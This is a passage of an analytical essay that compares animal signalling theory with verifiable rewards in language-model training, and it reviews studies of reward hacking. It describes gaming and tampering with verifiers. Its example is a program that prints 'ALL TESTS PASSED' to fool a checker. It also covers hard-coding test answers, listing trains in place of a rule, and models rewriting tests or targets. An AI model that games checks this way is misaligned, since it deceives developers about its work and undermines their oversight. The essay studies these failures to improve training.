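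At equilibrium, females judge every male in this range correctly. Each male above the minimum has a larger trait than would otherwise suit him, but females allow for the exaggeration. Similarly, if all cats arch their backs to look bigger, observers can allow for the arching and still judge each cat's size.

The 2018 paper suggests that the tails of barn swallows began with a steep slope and those of peacocks with a shallow one. An earlier study partly supports the suggestion about barn swallows, since it suggests that the tail length best for flight carries almost all the information a female would need. No one has observed how peacocks' tails evolved, so that part remains a hypothesis. The model also assumes that females perceive the trait perfectly. If a trait was only weakly related to quality from the start, real females would often have chosen wrongly, and the preference might never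 have evolved.

A ceiling on the trait can also destroy the honest equilibrium. If the best males would need a larger trait than any male can grow to signal their quality, they all end up at the maximum. Females can then no longer rank them, even if the trait reliably separates average males. This also changes how females respond to the other males, whose signals depend on those responses.

Researchers disagree about where indices belong in this range. Another biologist, Luke Holman, placed them at the low-cost end, opposite costly handicaps. According to the 2018 paper, a causal link between quality and signal can evolve in both low-cost and costly systems, so an index can lie anywhere in between. Strictly speaking, the paper's model contains no index, since any male can grow a trait of any size if he accepts the harm. But with β = 4, a male who copied the trait of a male one unit higher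 in quality would keep only 0.03% of his fitness. A field biologist who never saw such a male could easily conclude that the copy was impossible.

### How animal indices lose their hold

A signal usually has more than one cause. Large toads croak at a lower pitch because they have larger vocal organs, but cold also lowers a toad's croak. If all the toads in a pond are equally warm, the deepest croak comes from the largest. A small toad in cold water may sound like a larger one in warm water, even though size still affects both croaks, so a listener that ignored temperature would misjudge them. An index works only if the other causes of the signal are the same for every sender or the receiver can observe them.

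Red deer stags lengthen their vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips, when they roar. The tract strengthens some frequencies more than others, and these resonances are lower in a longer tract. Larger animals tend to have longer tracts. In *The descended larynx is not uniquely human*, Fitch and Reby (2001) used acoustic analysis of calling animals and studies of their anatomy to find that the larynx of male red and fallow deer rests about as low as a human's. Red deer stags pull it down further while they roar, as far as the breastbone. *Acoustics Today* (2011) gives the distance as more than 30 centimetres.

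A stag that lowers its larynx to roar could mislead listeners about the length of its vocal tract at rest. In a tube closed at one end, the resonances lie c/2L apart, where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tube. Suppose that a stag's vocal tract is 50 centimetres long at rest and that sound travels through it at 350 metres per second. The resonances are then 350 hertz apart. If the stag lengthens the tract by 30 centimetres, the spacing falls to about 219 hertz. A listener used to stags that roared with the larynx at rest would infer a resting length of 80 centimetres, which is 60% too long.

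Fitch and Reby suggested that stags lower the larynx to exaggerate their size. Their measurements show that stags lower it and that this lengthens the vocal tract, but do not by themselves show that a rival was ever deceived. If they are right, the first stags to do it made an index unreliable, though not necessarily permanently. In his letter, Maynard Smith puts the lowered larynx in the same class as the arched back, as a trait that is unreliable when it appears but reliable once the whole population has it. The larynx cannot go past the breastbone, so when every stag pulls it all the way down, the length of the tract again depends on the size of the animal. The resonances of this new roar are therefore an index of size again, but a listener that still judged by the old scale would overestimate every stag.

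A male fiddler crab's claw can mislead rivals if it has regrown. Each male has one greatly enlarged claw, which he waves at females and uses to fight other males, and he grows another if he loses it. *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab* (Backwell and colleagues, 2000) described males whose replacement claws were lighter and weaker than the originals but looked much the same to a rival before a fight. The size of an original claw is some guide to its strength because the claw grew as a weapon, but a regrown claw of similar size is much weaker. A later model, *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, compares honest signals, which double as weapons, with dishonest ones, which do not. Other things being equal, the honest signals evolved to be larger because they also helped their bearers fight. A rival that sees only the size of one claw cannot tell from this average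 difference whether that claw is an honest signal.

Mantis shrimps bluff in a similar way just after moulting, when they are soft and vulnerable. They still threaten intruders and often drive them off. Dawkins and Guilford attribute the stability of this bluff to the moulting cycle. Intruders presumably cannot tell a freshly moulted animal from a hardened one, and since each animal is soft for only part of its life, most threats come from animals that can carry them out. A threat display is therefore better evidence about mantis shrimps in general than about the animal making it.

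### What it costs receivers to check

In all of these failures, the receiver attends to the signal as closely as it can. Dawkins and Guilford argue that receivers often do not, because checking is a burden on them too. Most earlier models of signalling had placed the whole burden on the sender.

Their main example is again the red deer, this time the rate at which stags roar. A weak stag apparently cannot keep up a high rate, so the rate at full effort is a reliable guide to fighting ability. But a stag guarding his females roars slowly at first and speeds up only if the challenger does the same. The challenger can therefore find out how strong the defender is only by roaring at his own full rate, which may exhaust them both.

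Assessing males can also take up a female's time and put her in danger. A female sage grouse that prefers males who attend the display ground day after day must attend often enough herself to notice who is there. A female frog that listens to a calling male for a long time shares his risk of attracting a predator. The feature that makes a signal demanding to produce, such as its duration or variety, often makes it demanding to measure as well. Antlers are one exception, because they take a lot of resources to grow but a rival can judge their size at a glance.

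How much a receiver will give up for a signal depends on how much it can learn from it, and an animal that already knows which rival is strongest learns nothing from another display. Hens that are new to each other fight and display, and afterwards each remembers which birds have beaten her. Stags cannot rely on memory because their condition changes too fast. A stag guarding females has little time to eat and may lose weight throughout the mating season, so the result of last week's contest does not reliably predict today's.

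Receivers that meet too many senders to remember each one can learn about categories instead. A predator that has tasted one yellow-and-black insect avoids others that look like it. This saves the predator from more unpleasant meals, but it also protects harmless insects that have evolved the same colours. Dawkins and Guilford call such signals conventional because the receiver relies on its experience of similar senders instead of examining a property that this sender could not have faked.

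Receivers do still check occasionally, which Dawkins and Guilford call probing. Imagine a bird that meets a stranger with a high-status badge beside some food. It gains 8 if it challenges a cheat and loses 2 if it challenges a genuine fighter, and it gets 0 if it gives way. If a fraction f of the birds with badges are cheats, a challenge earns on average

8f − 2(1 − f) = 10f − 2.

A bird gains from challenging a badge only when more than 20% of badges are false. Below that level, birds give way, so cheats go unpunished and become more common. Above it, birds challenge, and cheats become rarer, provided that being exposed harms them enough to outweigh what they gain by cheating. Cheating therefore persists, but stays rare enough that the badge remains informative.

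If the food is worth more, so that exposing a cheat brings 18 instead of 8, challenging is worthwhile as soon as cheats exceed 10%. Dawkins and Guilford cite a field observation that fits this pattern. Birds respected badges more when food was scattered than when it lay in one clump, and each scattered item was presumably less worth fighting over.

Dawkins and Guilford conclude that truly honest, costly signals will be uncommon and dishonest ones widespread. Their reasoning better supports a weaker claim, that receivers may tolerate some cheating even when a better signal is available. In the example above, how much they tolerate depends on the cost of a challenge. If challenging a genuine fighter cost 0.1 instead of 2, and exposing a cheat still brought 8, challenges would be worthwhile once cheats made up little more than 1% of the badge wearers. How common dishonesty is in nature therefore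 depends on costs that their paper does not measure. They do cite several documented cases of dishonesty, including fish that mimic females to steal matings and birds that lay eggs in the nests of their own species.

Dawkins and Guilford also point out that uncontrolled variation can blur a signal even when it is necessarily linked to quality. Even a perfect guide to strength would not predict every fight, because the stronger animal sometimes loses by chance. The claim that a signal cannot be faked therefore applies only to a given body, receiver and reading of the signal. A stag's roar reveals his size only if his larynx has reached its limit and his rival attends to the resonances. The basic pitch of the voice, which the vocal folds set, is a poor guide to body size in adult red deer and many other mammals, so a rival that relied on pitch could misjudge a stag's size even if the stag had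 faked nothing.

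## Whether verifiable rewards are index signals

The claim that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker treats a verifier's acceptance like a tiger's scratch mark. If only a correct response can pass, then however hard training pushes on the reward, it can only produce more correct responses. Written out, the argument needs three premises:

1. Only route: a response passes only if it has the quality that the check's author set out to establish.
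2. No tampering: the policy cannot alter the check or the way the training software reads its result.
3. Right quality: the quality that the check establishes is the one the developers want.

If all three premises hold, every accepted response has the quality the developers want. The only-route and no-tampering premises together make acceptance an index, and the right-quality premise makes it an index of something useful. A tiger's scratch mark, for example, is an index of its size even if a rival would benefit more from knowing the tiger's health.

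Nobody seems to have compared verifiers with index signals directly, so the argument here combines two separate literatures. The nearest comparison is in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, where McCoy and Haig liken honest signalling to high-stakes testing in schools. Quality is hard to measure directly, so schools rely on tests, and teachers then teach to the test without improving education. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends "unfakeable" signals, which are difficult or impossible to send unless what they indicate is true, but the senders it considers are companies that develop AI, not models in training. The paper also treats fakeability as a matter of degree, which suits verifiers well.

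### Four checks against the three premises

The only-route premise is trivially true if the quality can be defined as passing the check, since every test suite is a perfect index of passing that test suite. The premise has content only if the quality is defined before looking at what passes. Here, for a program that compares final answers, the quality is a right answer. For unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, it is that the program does what the task asks on every input. For a formal proof, it is that the given statement follows from the axioms.

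On this reading, final-answer matching fits the only-route premise well, because a wrong answer fails if the reference answer is right and the comparison is strict. Unit tests fit it less well. When the tests are visible, a program for the median task can pass by storing the five lists and their medians. Hiding the tests prevents this, but the program that returns the middle entry still passes if all the hidden lists have odd length. A formal proof fits the premise best, because a statement follows from the axioms exactly when it has a valid derivation from them.

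In a commentary on John and colleagues, David Haig argues that criteria that are easy to read give agents more room to game them, and that people may strive harder for excellence when they do not know how their work will be judged. This is a reason to hide the tests from a student who would otherwise study the marking scheme, but it applies less to a policy in training, because training reinforces whatever passes the tests even if the policy does not know what they are.

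Tests are also one-sided in a way that proofs are not. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained language models to judge whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function failed, which a program could check by comparing the function's output with that of a reference solution. A correct function has no such input, so the reward for a counterexample meets the only-route premise. The answer "correct" comes with no similar evidence to check. A verifier can only run tests, so it will reward "correct" for every buggy function whose bug the tests miss. To imitate this, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a fixed reward for "correct" whether or not it was true.

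Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. A model can back the verdict "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow, and a program can check both. When only verdicts with a valid proof or list earned a reward, the models called 90% to 99.5% of the underivable puzzles underivable throughout training. When an unproved "derivable" also earned a large enough reward, many runs ended with that share at 20% or lower. This shows that rewarding one kind of unchecked answer can undo an otherwise sound reward. It does not show how often real test suites fail in this way, because Bottman and Oblomkov added the extra reward on purpose and the model had only 3 billion parameters.

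Verifiers also differ in how easily a policy can tamper with them. In final-answer matching, the policy supplies only text. The weak point is the software that extracts the final answer, since a lenient version might accept a response that lists several candidates. With unit tests, the response is a program that runs on the verifier's machine. Unless the developers isolate it from the tests, it might read or overwrite them, or end the run in a way that the training software counts as a pass. Leaving the tests out of the prompt doesn't prevent this, because the program may find them once it runs. A proof checker reads the proof as data and checks it against a statement that someone else has fixed, so the policy has less to tamper with.

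A program that passes by interfering with the tests uses a checker loophole, a way to be accepted by manipulating the verifier instead of doing the task. The middle-entry program passes because of weak tests, which run as designed but check too little. More tests would catch the middle-entry program but might not prevent the interference.

Final-answer matching fails the right-quality premise. Developers already have the answers to the training problems, and they usually want a model that can work out the answers to new ones. A policy that guesses among four options still earns the reward a quarter of the time. Unit tests are closer to what developers want, since a working program is useful in itself, but they don't measure whether anyone can maintain it. A formal proof of a fixed statement may be exactly what a mathematician wants, if the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

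| Check | Only route | No tampering | Right quality | Is acceptance an index? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer matching | Holds if the reference is right and the comparison strict | Mostly holds; extracting the answer is the weak point | Fails for reasoning, since guesses count | Of a right answer, not of the ability to find one |
| Visible unit tests | Fails; a program can contain the expected outputs | Depends on isolation | Holds for behaviour, not for clarity | No |
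| Hidden unit tests | Fails for errors on untested inputs | Depends on isolation, which hiding does not provide | Holds for behaviour, not for clarity | No, though faking is harder |
| Formal proof of a fixed statement | Holds if the checker's rules are valid and correctly implemented | Holds if the checker is out of the policy's reach | Depends on what the formal statement says | Yes, of the formal statement |

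The checks that come closest to being index signals verify narrow properties. Another commentary on John and colleagues, by Wendy Higgins and co-authors, describes a similar trade-off in psychology, where making a measure easier to read and communicate can make it less faithful to what researchers want to measure. Programs are not necessarily limited to checking trivial properties, but a developer who insists on an index will often have to reward a quality that differs from the one the training was meant to improve.

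Failures of different premises also call for different responses. In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues distinguish open proxy failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimisation, from closed proxy failure, in which optimisation makes it worse. Relying more on the proxy may still help in an open failure but tends to do harm in a closed one. For example, more training on a test suite that doesn't measure clarity may still produce more working programs. But if the suite rewards programs that hard-code the expected outputs, more training may produce more of those. An open failure can also become closed during a run, as when training starts to make code less clear in order to pass more tests.

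### Soundness and computational soundness

Computer scientists have exact terms for part of this. In a proof system, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The system is complete if an honest prover can get every true statement accepted, and sound if no prover can get a false one accepted. Many systems involve random choices, so the definition of soundness usually allows a small error ε. For every false statement x and every prover P, however powerful,

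Pr[the verifier accepts x from P] ≤ ε.

Computational soundness narrows the guarantee from every prover to those with limited resources, typically those whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A false statement may then have a convincing "proof", but no such prover has enough time to find it.

In RLVR, the verifier checks the claim that a particular response is correct for a particular prompt. It is unsound if it accepts a wrong response and incomplete if it rejects a correct one. Strict answer matching against a correct reference is sound for the claim that the answer is correct, but not for the claim that the model reached it by reasoning.

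The soundness error of unit tests depends on how often the program fails. Suppose a program fails on a fraction δ of all inputs, and the verifier draws k fresh inputs at random after receiving it. The program passes with probability (1 − δ)ᵏ. If it fails on half of all inputs, it passes five tests about 3% of the time. If it fails on 1% of inputs, it passes 100 tests about 37% of the time, and the verifier would need 459 tests to bring this below 1%. No number of random tests gives a useful bound for every incorrect program, because a program may fail on a single rare input. The formula also no longer applies if a training run reuses the same tests, because training then selects programs that happen to pass them.

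Soundness corresponds closely to an index signal. Both exclude every sender without the quality, whatever the sender would gain. Computational soundness is closer to an index that holds for senders of limited ability than to a costly signal, although costly signals also involve limited resources. Similarly, a scratch mark two metres up a tree trunk is an index only among animals that cannot climb. A bad sender can fake a costly signal at a loss, whereas a prover facing a computationally sound system cannot find a false proof, even if it would gain a great deal from one. A larger reward would not help unless the prover spent it on more computers.

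Ordinary wording blurs this difference. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) introduces Spence's theory as an account of how people can convey their abilities in a way that "cannot be faked". It later explains that the costs stop deceptive types from sending the signal "with impunity". Under the second description, deceptive types can still send the signal, but they bear a cost for doing so.

Keith Harris makes a related distinction in his commentary on John and colleagues. He follows three rates: how fast senders increase their investment in a signal (Δs), how fast the marginal cost of the signal falls (Δm) and how fast receivers change their preference for it (Δp). A signal may look like an index because its marginal cost stays high, so that Δm is close to zero, or because senders cannot manipulate its level, so that Δs is close to zero. Harris counts the first kind as costly signalling. To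 show that a signal is of the second kind, a biologist would have to find a mechanism that limits Δs and is unrelated to the cost of production.

Acceptance by a sound proof checker is an index signal, because no amount of effort can produce a valid proof of something that does not follow. Computational soundness relies on false proofs being hard to find, and practice is not expected to make finding them easier. A hidden test suite has neither protection, because even if passing it without solving the task is hard at the start of training, it may become easier as the policy learns to repeat whatever has passed.

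An unsound verifier may still train a good policy. Soundness must hold against every possible prover, including the most capable, and a policy is only one of them. A test suite that would pass many incorrect programs does no harm in a run that never samples any of them. Soundness matters more as search gets longer and models get more capable, since both bring the policy closer to the worst-case prover.

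### Training changes the sender

Economists separate two problems that arise when one party knows more than another. With a hidden type, the uninformed party wants to find out what the other is like, as Spence's employer wants to know an applicant's ability. With a hidden action, it wants to influence what the other does, as an employer wants staff to work hard when nobody is watching. The theory of animal signals is mostly about hidden types. A tiger's size is already fixed when it reaches up the trunk, and whether others believe the signal does not change it. RLVR is mostly about hidden actions, because each update changes the policy and developers use the reward more to improve a model than to rank finished ones.

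This difference favours a verifier that meets the only-route premise, because rewarding its acceptances can create the quality they indicate, whereas education in Spence's model need not make workers more productive. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how often the checker accepted a model's attempts to certify that a puzzle was underivable. Training that rewarded only valid certificates raised the rate from 77% to 86% for one starting model and from 66% to 77% for another.

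They also separated the effect of a real check from the effect of the reward itself. In a control they call the lottery, answering "underivable" was rewarded at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The lottery initially gave the same average reward as the checker, but nothing extra for improvement. Both kinds of run also offered a guaranteed reward for answering "derivable" without a proof, set slightly above what an honest attempt initially earned on average. When honest attempts earned 95% of the guaranteed reward, all four runs with the checker first became less honest and then recovered, ending with the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of underivable puzzles. All four lottery runs collapsed. On harder puzzles, where honest attempts earned 92%, none of the three runs with the checker recovered fully, but they ended at 20% to 47%, while the lottery runs ended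 at 0.2% or less. Since the average rewards initially matched, the causal link between success and reward must account for the gap.

The same difference is harmful when the verifier is flawed. A small tiger's body limits how high it can reach, and a season of scratching will not change that, but every update changes the parameters that determine whether a policy can exploit a verifier. Evidence that the current model cannot fake a check is therefore only weak evidence that it will still be unable to after another thousand updates.

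Dishonest behaviour also does not show that a model lacks the quality. On the easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, before reinforcement learning began. The probe could still read the right verdict after honesty had collapsed. The model still carried the information that a puzzle was underivable when it answered "derivable". An observer who took its answers as an index of its internal representations would have misjudged its type, because training had changed only the action.

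### A verifier that stays the same

Animal receivers also change, though over generations. McCoy and Haig describe an arms race they call the proxy treadmill, in which senders find ways to produce a signal with less effort and receivers respond by demanding more of it or something new. In one of the cases, as John and colleagues retell it, the mother's body used luteinizing hormone in early pregnancy as a sign that an embryo was viable. Primate and horse embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it. Mothers came to require more, embryos produced more, and mutations gave the embryos' hormone new forms, some of which last longer in the blood.

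A verifier usually stays fixed for a whole training run. In Harris's terms, Δp is zero while Δs may be large, and he expects inflated signals to persist longer when receivers adjust slowly compared with senders. Developers can revise the verifier between runs, which restores the treadmill, but only as fast as people can attend to it. John and colleagues warn that every change to a proxy gives agents new openings, so a revised test suite may close one loophole and create another. Harris says his framework still needs a full model, and that nobody had yet modelled what happens when the marginal cost of a signal falls over time. His framework therefore better supports the claim that inflated signals last longer when receivers adjust slowly than any prediction of how fast signals will change.

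When a check is sound, it helps that the check is fixed, because a receiver that can adapt can also drift. In the process Ronald Fisher described, a peahen that prefers short tails has short-tailed sons, whom other peahens reject, so a preference for long tails can persist even if the tails no longer indicate anything else about the male. A fixed proof checker cannot start accepting a proof because other checkers accept it. If it was right to accept an argument at the start of training, it is right to accept it at the end, and developers don't have to keep improving it in an arms race with the model.

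### What a fake costs

An animal that fakes a signal may be penalised, either by the effort of producing it or later, when others find out. *How online misinformation works* (2025) notes, for example, that species from ground squirrels to vervet monkeys ignore or ostracise individuals that often give unreliable signals. A policy in training faces neither penalty. When the verifier accepts a hack, the policy gets the same reward as for a correct response, and it has no later interaction in which it could be punished. In the condition for honest costly signals, c_B is therefore zero, so any positive benefit makes faking profitable.

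A small tiger that somehow reached the height of a large one might still have to fight the rival it had misled, but a response that gets past a verifier faces no comparable consequence. This difference counts almost entirely against verifiable rewards, because their resistance to exploitation then depends wholly on the only-route and no-tampering premises. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* suggests that a cost can compensate when a signal is fakeable in theory, but ordinary RLVR imposes no such cost.

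Some training objectives do subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from the model it started as, which discourages responses that the starting model would rarely have given. But an ingenious correct solution may be just as unusual as a hack. The penalty then applies equally to both, like a fee charged to every sender, and cannot separate them by itself.

The remaining barrier is the difficulty of finding a hack. Suppose a policy produces a particular hack once in a million responses. A run that samples 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of finding it, and a run that samples 10 million is almost certain to. The barrier therefore depends on how many responses the run samples, which developers increase for other reasons. Unlike the burden of a peacock's tail, the barrier also disappears with use, since each update that rewards the hack makes the policy more likely to produce it again.

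There is one setting in which dishonesty has a price even though the verifier never detects it. A policy that gives one answer forgoes the reward it might have earned with another. In the experiments of Bottman and Oblomkov, a bluff pays b for certain, while an honest attempt pays r with probability p. A simple comparison predicts that training favours the attempt when

pr > b.

If a valid counterexample earns r = 1, the code model with p = 0.735 earns 0.735 on average from honest attempts, so bluffing earns less than honesty at b = 0.5 and more at b = 0.9. Across seven experimental conditions, including two code models and a set of school mathematics problems on which a model could answer "I don't know", no run with pr above b ended in a collapse of honesty. This is costly signalling in the sense that Fraser defends, with forgone reward as the cost, though Számadó and colleagues would call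 it a trade-off. It works only because the developers know which answer they cannot check and can reward it less. An unrecognised hack earns the full reward, so the policy forgoes nothing by choosing it.

In his commentary on the ecological examples of John and colleagues, Peter Nonacs proposes that whether a proxy succeeds depends on how much harm mistakes do and who suffers it. His first example is that chicks carry no mark proving who their father is, though in principle they could. A father would feed a chick more if a mark proved it was his, but a chick exposed as another male's might be killed, so chicks as a group may do better without one. His other example is warning colours, which predators continue to heed even when harmless mimics make them quite inaccurate, because a predator that ignores a genuine warning may die.

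Nonacs also denies that two of the original cases are failures. If a peahen's goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible, choosing a male with a showy tail helps even when the tail makes him less healthy, because her sons will inherit his attractiveness. Newborn marsupials race for a teat, but the females must also survive to become mothers, so selection should favour the balance between strong forearms and general health that gives them the best chance of doing so.

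John and colleagues reply that no goal is the correct one, and that a proxy fails or succeeds only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. The taste for showy tails can serve each peahen and still harm the population, because a population that never developed it would waste less energy and be fitter on average. On the marsupials, they answer that a newborn has to win the race before it can become a mother, so it has reason to put as much as possible into winning. All the newborns would be better off if they could agree to halve the size of their front paws, since only relative speed matters. They do not accept the missing paternity mark as a proxy failure, because the chicks gain by not signalling, but they welcome mimicry as a case of an outsider exploiting a proxy that works between two other parties.

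The reply is persuasive about goals, and it applies directly to the right-quality premise. A test suite alone can't show whether a passing program is a failure, because that depends on whose purpose the program was meant to serve. But these answers address only how to classify Nonacs's examples, not his claim about costs. In RLVR, neither the sender nor the verifier bears the cost of an accepted error. Developers and users do, often long after the run. A predator that misreads a warning finds out as soon as it bites, while a developer may see only a rising reward.

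## Why unit tests get gamed

A wrong program can earn reward from unit tests in two ways, through weak tests or through a checker loophole.

### Weak tests and checker loopholes

Suppose the task is to write a function that turns a whole number into an English ordinal, so that 1 becomes "1st" and 12 becomes "12th". A policy might write this program, in which `n % 100` stands for the last two digits of the number and `n % 10` for the last one:

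```python
def ordinal(n):
    if n % 100 == 11:
        return f"{n}th"
    endings = {1: "st", 2: "nd", 3: "rd"}
    return f"{n}{endings.get(n % 10, 'th')}"
```

The program handles 11 as an exception but not 12 or 13, so it returns "12nd" and "13rd". It makes the same mistakes at 112, 113, 212 and so on. If the tests cover only 1, 2, 3, 4, 11 and 21, the program passes them all. These tests are weak, and adding one for 12 would catch the mistake.

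Now suppose the verifier decides whether a program has passed by searching the printed output for a line that the test software prints after a successful run. The policy could then write this:

```python
def ordinal(n):
    print("ALL TESTS PASSED")
```

This program returns nothing, so it is wrong for every number. It passes because of a checker loophole: the verifier cannot distinguish the program's output from that of the test software. Adding a test on the number 12, or a thousand other tests, would not catch it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching verifiers for such defects before training starts, and warns that a verifier can reward useless code if it accepts printed output as evidence of correctness.

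A program that stores the answers to the visible tests also exploits weak tests rather than a faulty verifier. Adding more visible tests would not stop this, because the policy can store those answers too.

### What a larger suite catches

The program that forgets 12 and 13 is wrong for 2 numbers in every 100, so it passes k random tests with probability 0.98ᵏ.

| Number of tests | Program wrong on 2% of inputs, random tests | Program that stores the answers, visible tests |
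|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 100% |
| 20 | 67% | 100% |
| 105 | 12% | 100% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 100% |

In a training run that reuses its tests, the 67% is instead the chance that a suite of 20 random tests includes no number ending in 12 or 13. A suite with that gap accepts the faulty program every time the policy writes it. Random tests are also a slow way to find this mistake. A programmer who remembers how English treats 12 and 13 can find it with one test, but one who has forgotten may write many tests and still miss it.

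*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such gaps affect a policy. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and its extension MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the tasks, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and only the extra tests in five others. Each run lasted 400 steps, and all other settings were the same. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the resulting models on tasks they had not trained on.

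The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the extra tests, but the models trained on them were almost as good as the others. On the new tasks, the models trained on the extra tests led by 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest harmless difference. Most of the additional reward therefore reflected lenient marking, with little measurable effect on ability.

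The policy also did not learn to exploit the gaps more as training went on. Of the programs rewarded for passing the original tests, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the tasks where wrong programs most often passed the original tests, untrained models usually made the same characteristic errors. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones, but limits this conclusion to small models, simple tasks and short runs.

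A program that failed the extra tests was not necessarily wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 such cases from the main experiment and confirmed a real mistake in 47.57% of them (confidence interval about 36% to 61%). In most of the others, the fault lay with the extra tests or the software around them. For example, some tests rejected correct code, and others used inputs that the task did not allow. The shares of confirmed mistakes for two other small models were 45% and 63%. The much larger test suite therefore caught many errors that the original tests had missed, but it also rejected some correct programs.

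### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

The mistake with 12 and 13 earns reward on only one task. Training can reinforce a shortcut more often when it works on every task of the same kind. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied such a shortcut in logic puzzles about trains.

Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a model can also answer "train0 goes east", which repeats a fact from the puzzle and predicts nothing about any other train. The usual verifier only checks which of the given trains an answer classifies as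 eastbound, so it accepts both answers.

Helff and colleagues check each answer a second time, on the same puzzle with new names for the trains and cars. Colours and other attributes stay the same, so the rule about red cars still works. "train0 goes east" fails because the renamed puzzle has no train0. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one. Comparing the answer with a reference rule would not solve the problem, because a correct rule can take many forms.

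They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of 250, with one attempt at each. Shortcuts were rare in the two easier tiers for every model except GPT-5 nano, which took 37 in the second tier. The results for some of the models in the two harder tiers were:

| Model | Medium: solved with a rule | Medium: shortcuts | Hard: solved with a rule | Hard: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 3 | 50% | 1 |
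| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 74% | 23 | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 50% | 14 | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 26% | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 147 | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 11% | 3 | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 11% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 0 | 1% | 0 |

The comparison by Helff and colleagues is consistent with RLVR encouraging shortcuts, but it can't separate RLVR from other differences between the models. They conclude that the shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since GPT-4o and the other models trained without it took none. But OLMo-3, an open model trained with RLVR, also took none at either of the two sizes tested. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13. Helff and colleagues also had to presume how developers had trained the closed models, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the roughly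 500 shortcuts they found.

Models took more shortcuts as the puzzles got harder, partly because they left more puzzles unsolved. At high effort, GPT-5 mini took 23 shortcuts on medium puzzles and 59 on hard ones, but as a share of the puzzles it failed to solve with a rule, shortcuts rose only from about 35% to about 42%. Greater effort increased GPT-5 mini's shortcuts from none to more than 80, but it also raised the share of hard puzzles solved with a rule from 8% to 44%.

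Some answers wrote the list as a rule, in which a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through all the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut, but the answers may have taken this form because the task asked for a rule. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that checking outputs cannot show what the model represented internally.

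Their training experiment gives stronger evidence about cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with a stricter verifier that based the reward on the renamed puzzles. With the usual verifier, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then scores on the originals kept rising while scores on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

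The two runs differed only in the verifier, so the weaker check must have caused the gap. The result does not meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because the score on the renamed puzzles stopped rising but did not fall. Even after the renaming, the stricter check would pass a list that described each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of its cars instead of its name. Such a list would be closer to a rule than a list of names, but could be just as useless for new trains.

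### A few bad examples

A model may also bring a habit of hacking from an earlier stage of training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3 × 7 + 5 to reach 26. The model receives the problem and the test in separate files, and the researchers deliberately let it change both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, making the problem easier or rewriting the test. The researchers kept the original problem, so they could always tell whether the model had solved it.

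When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this reward, only two learned to hack it. The others got better at the game. The researchers then added a common preparatory step, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions from a stronger one. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and the filter missed these hacks because it used the same flawed test as the reward. They made up about 1.2% of the solutions kept, or fewer than 200.

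After imitating these solutions, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero. Reinforcement learning then sharply raised the rate in several models that had previously resisted hacking. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. To confirm the cause, the researchers removed the hacks from the worked solutions and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model hardly hacked and solved the original problem about 78% of the time.

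Other models were less susceptible. Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, while the rates for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Llama 3.2 3B's resistance depended on how common the hacks were. With a smaller set of 2,000 solutions, only 100 of which (5%) were hacks, it went on to hack about 80% of the time. The proportion of hacks therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least for small models.

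The examples also influenced which hack a model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without any examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. Wang and colleagues describe tampering with tests and other parts of the environment as the last stage of an escalation that occurs as models become more capable. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is small by current standards, so its behaviour suggests that tampering may depend as much on which files a model can edit as on how capable it is.

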